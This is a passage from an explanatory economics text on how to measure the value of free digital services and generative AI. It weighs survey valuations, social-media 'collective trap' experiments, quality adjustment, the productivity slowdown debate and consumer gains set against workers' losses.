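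Valuations have risen since then. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, put the annual surplus at $116 billion in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026. The average valuation per user rose from $98 to $124.50 a month, and the median from about $3 to about $11. An online tracker, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, gives $183 billion for July 2026. The increase after March came from growth in the number of users, as the average valuation fell slightly.

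Nobody who answered the 2025 and 2026 surveys had to give up AI. The respondents came from an online panel that people choose to join, so they may be more enthusiastic about technology than most AI users. But 12% of respondents in March 2026 refused even the highest offer of $500, and the calculation leaves out any value they place on AI above that amount. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low. Its growth is probably more reliable than its level because the same biases affect each survey.

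Hypothetical questions can produce very large values. In the 2019 study, the median American wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without e-mail and $3,648 to go without digital maps. *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the search figure hard to believe. The search figure is about a third of a full-time worker's annual earnings at the 2025 median wage.

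Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people usually state lower values when asked what they would pay for something than when asked what they would accept to give it up, and that the difference can be very large for free digital goods. Part of the reason is that people can demand any sum but cannot pay more than they have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest that many people need search and e-mail for their jobs. If so, the answers partly reflect what would happen to a worker who lost e-mail while her colleagues kept it, rather than what would happen if everyone lost it and her employer had to manage without it.

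### Services people use because others do

This problem is most serious for social media. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested it with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much the student would need to be paid, or would pay, for all participating students at their university to leave together.

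| Average value of four weeks' access to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| If only the student leaves | $55 | $47 |
| If the researchers also ask the other participants to leave | $39 | $37 |
| If all the participants leave, including the student | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative numbers mean that the average user would pay to have the platform switched off for everyone. Bursztyn and colleagues' framework connects the first and last rows:

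*value of access to one user = value to her of the platform existing + cost to her of being left out while others use it*

TikTok's existence made the average student worse off by $24. She still wanted $55 to quit on her own, because being left out would have cost her $79, which is $55 more than the harm from TikTok's existence. The usual method counts that $55 as a benefit.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report that fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a platform they would rather see switched off. The researchers call this situation a product market trap. Navigation apps, which they tested for comparison, still had a large positive value when everyone would lose them.

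The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Students may also care more than older people about what their friends are doing. The general shutdown was unlikely, since it required the researchers to recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. And 60% of TikTok users would pay for a four-week shutdown, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, so some may want a month's break together and then want the app back.

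The AI surveys asked people only about giving up AI individually, not about everyone giving it up together. Someone who uses AI at work might demand a lot to give it up because her colleagues would keep it, even if she would prefer that nobody at work had it. People who use AI for work valued it more, which could reflect either its usefulness or a fear of falling behind.

Another way to check these valuations is to measure how people feel after they leave a platform. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, run with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and everyone else $25 to stay off for one week.

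By the end, people who had left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, roughly the difference between the 50th and 52nd percentiles. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. For comparison, psychological treatments in one large review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations on average.

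So people may want payment to give up a service and still feel slightly better without it. This does not prove that the price is wrong, because they may value news or contact with friends enough to accept a slightly worse mood. The experiment was also narrower than a test of life without social media, because participants left while most of their friends stayed. Other phone apps took up most of the time participants had spent on Facebook and all of the time they had spent on Instagram.

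### Better goods at the same price

Statistics can also miss improvements in things people pay for. Suppose this year's phone costs the same as last year's but has a much better camera. Statisticians should record a fall in price, because the same money buys a better phone. If they record no change, they overstate inflation and therefore understate growth in real output and real wages.

Statisticians can adjust a product's recorded price for changes in quality by estimating how much buyers pay for each feature. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began doing this for smartphones only in January 2018. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that improvements in smartphones add about 0.63 percentage points a year to growth in consumers' welfare, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 points for Facebook. The smartphone figure comes from how much money people in a Dutch university laboratory would accept to give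 up their phone's camera, so it may not apply to the United States.

Such errors matter a lot for the claim that typical pay has barely risen. Suppose the price index in the Economic Policy Institute's tracker has overstated inflation by half a percentage point a year since 1979. Correcting it would double the growth in typical pay, from 34% to 68%. But the tracker uses the same index for productivity, so productivity growth would also rise, from 93% to 143%. Typical pay would still have to be about 45% higher to have kept up with productivity.

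Fix (2020), in *Debunking the ‘Productivity-Pay Gap’*, makes this point differently. He correctly argues that output measured in dollars is also somebody's income, so the chart compares typical workers' income with everyone's average income, a comparison that needs no price index. He also rejects official productivity figures altogether, because a comparison of output depends on the prices used to add up different goods.

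In his example, Alice grows 1 ton of corn and 5 tons of potatoes, while Bob grows 5 tons of corn and 1 ton of potatoes. At $100 a ton for corn and $20 for potatoes, Bob produces $520 and Alice $200. If the two prices swap, Alice produces $520 and Bob $200. This dependence on prices is a real problem, but the example is extreme, and the size of the distortion depends on how much relative prices and quantities change between updates of the price weights.

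Counting free services slightly narrows the gap between productivity growth and pay growth, because a given sum is a larger percentage of a typical worker's pay than of average output. In the invented town described earlier, output per hour rose from $40 to $48, or 20%, while the median worker's real pay rose from $20 to $21, or 5%. Suppose each worker also gains free services worth $1 per hour worked. The median worker's gain doubles to 10%, but the value of output per hour also rises by $1, bringing its growth to 22.5%. The gap therefore shrinks only from 15 percentage points to 12.5.

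### Was the productivity slowdown an illusion?

US output per hour grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Some economists suggested that growth only appeared to slow because statisticians were failing to count new digital products. Syverson (2017) tested this idea in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* and found little support for it.

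If uncounted digital products explained the productivity slowdown, it should have been worst in the countries that make or use the most digital technology. Syverson found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much digital technology they produced or consumed.

Syverson also looked at incomes. If firms were paying people to make products and then giving those products away, total income should have exceeded measured output. It did, but he found that the gap began before the slowdown and came from unusually high profits, not from pay.

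Unmeasured gains would also have to be very large to explain the productivity slowdown. Syverson calculated that GDP in 2016 would have been about $3 trillion higher, or $9,200 per person, if productivity growth had not slowed. The $183 billion surplus from generative AI in 2026 is about 6% of that $3 trillion. If the survey values for search engines are right, 200 million adults at $17,530 each would gain $3.5 trillion a year. But people were already using search engines widely in 2004, so much of that value arrived before productivity slowed.

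Measurement error can explain the productivity slowdown only if statisticians miss more now than they used to, and they never counted most of what people gained from radio and television either. *The slowdown in manufacturing productivity growth* (2017) lists a 2016 study by Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf among those that tested this explanation. They found that errors in measuring computer hardware were already large before the slowdown. Correcting them made the slowdown in labour productivity look worse, because the United States had made more of its own hardware in the earlier period. They also argued that free services mostly help people get more from their leisure, which is a real benefit but does not mean that businesses produce more per hour.

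### Public services

Public services usually have no price that reflects their value to users, so statisticians estimate much of government output from what governments pay their staff. Suppose ten clerks in a benefits office process 1,000 claims a week, and new software lets eight do the same work. Claimants receive the same service, but measured output falls by about a fifth along with the wage bill. Measured output per hour therefore stays the same, although each clerk actually processes a quarter more claims per hour.

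Counting claims instead would solve that problem, but an office that rushed its decisions would then look more productive. Researchers can also ask people what they would pay for a public service, as *Valuing Mobile Health* did for a national digital health programme. This method again has the weaknesses of hypothetical questions, and people who have never paid for a service may have little idea what to answer.

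### Do gains to consumers answer a complaint from workers?

Companies keep very little of the value of their inventions, according to an influential estimate by the economist William Nordhaus. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cited his figure as 2.2% in 2019, and in a 2026 paper as around 3% for major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. The rest went to consumers, largely because competition lowered prices and rivals copied successful inventions.

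This estimate is strong evidence against the claim that firms keep all the benefits of technology. But it covers a period before most of the recent fall in workers' share of income, so it may not describe today's largest technology firms. Consumers' surplus from AI also looks large relative to AI revenue partly because so many people use free versions, which companies may not offer forever.

Nordhaus's 97% also cannot simply be added to workers' pay, because real wages already reflect lower prices. Only free goods and unmeasured improvements in quality are additional.

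Those extra gains can be small compared with what some workers lose. At the March 2026 valuation, a year of generative AI is worth about $138 to the median user and an average of about $1,500 across all users. Long-serving Dutch workers whose firms automated lost an average of 9% of a year's earnings in total over five years. For someone earning $50,000 a year, that is $4,500, more than 30 times the annual value of generative AI to the median user. Workers who lose earnings also benefit from many other products, as do people whose jobs were never at risk.

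Nationally, one percentage point of the labour share is worth about $250 billion a year, so the entire consumer surplus from generative AI equals about three-quarters of a point. The labour share has fallen by about 11 points since 2000, though technology caused only part of that fall.

Consumer gains affect whether people are better off overall, but they are a weaker answer to someone who complains that her work earns her a smaller share of what the economy produces. A telephone operator replaced by a mechanical switch could make cheaper or quicker calls afterwards, like everyone else, but she was one of the few who lost their jobs to make that possible.

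### Costs that no account records

GDP can also rise because of harm. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives the example of accidents and pollution, which lead to spending on repairs and cleanup. Retraining a dismissed worker and treating addiction also add to GDP, but it includes no deduction for the extra deaths from drugs and alcohol that Gihleb and colleagues linked to robots.

Losing a job can damage someone's career for years, as it did for some of the American telephone operators. Economists call this scarring, and most of it does not show up in average wages.

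Insecurity is even harder to see, because it affects people who never lose their jobs. In the March 2026 survey of AI users, 20% thought it very or somewhat likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years. If they are wrong, wage figures will show no drop in their pay, but they may have spent five years worrying, put off buying a home or accepted smaller pay rises.

Many free services reduce their users' privacy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that their method already accounts for this, since someone who dislikes handing over her data will demand less money to give the service up. That works only if she knows what data the company collects and how it might use them. Asking people directly to put a price on their privacy doesn't work well either. *Pricing through health apps generated data* explains that people with strong concerns tend to refuse to imagine selling their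 health data, which produces extreme answers, so the study asked people to choose between realistic offers.

### What wellbeing data can add

Surveys of happiness and life satisfaction can capture harms and benefits that have no market price. Researchers can convert these into money by comparing the effect of an experience with that of income, a method that *Unlocking Happiness* applies to leisure activities. For example, if an extra $10,000 a year goes with 0.1 points more life satisfaction, and fear of losing one's job goes with 0.3 points less, the method would value the harm from that fear at $30,000 a year.

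The result depends heavily on the estimated effect of income. If an extra $10,000 of income raised satisfaction by 0.2 points, the cost of the fear would fall to $15,000. The method also assumes that life satisfaction reflects everything that matters to people, and that the fear lowers satisfaction rather than unhappiness making people more fearful.

That last assumption is often unsafe. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimated effects of social media differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions. Simply comparing people who use AI with people who don't could be just as misleading.

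Randomized experiments avoid this problem, but they usually last weeks and change one person's situation at a time, so they can't show how decades of automation affected a whole society. National trends cover longer periods but mix the effects of technology with everything else that influences mood. In Allcott and colleagues' sample, Republicans' emotional state was 0.48 standard deviations better than Democrats', after adjusting for other demographic differences. The effect of leaving Facebook was one-eighth as large, so a national average could easily hide an effect of that size.
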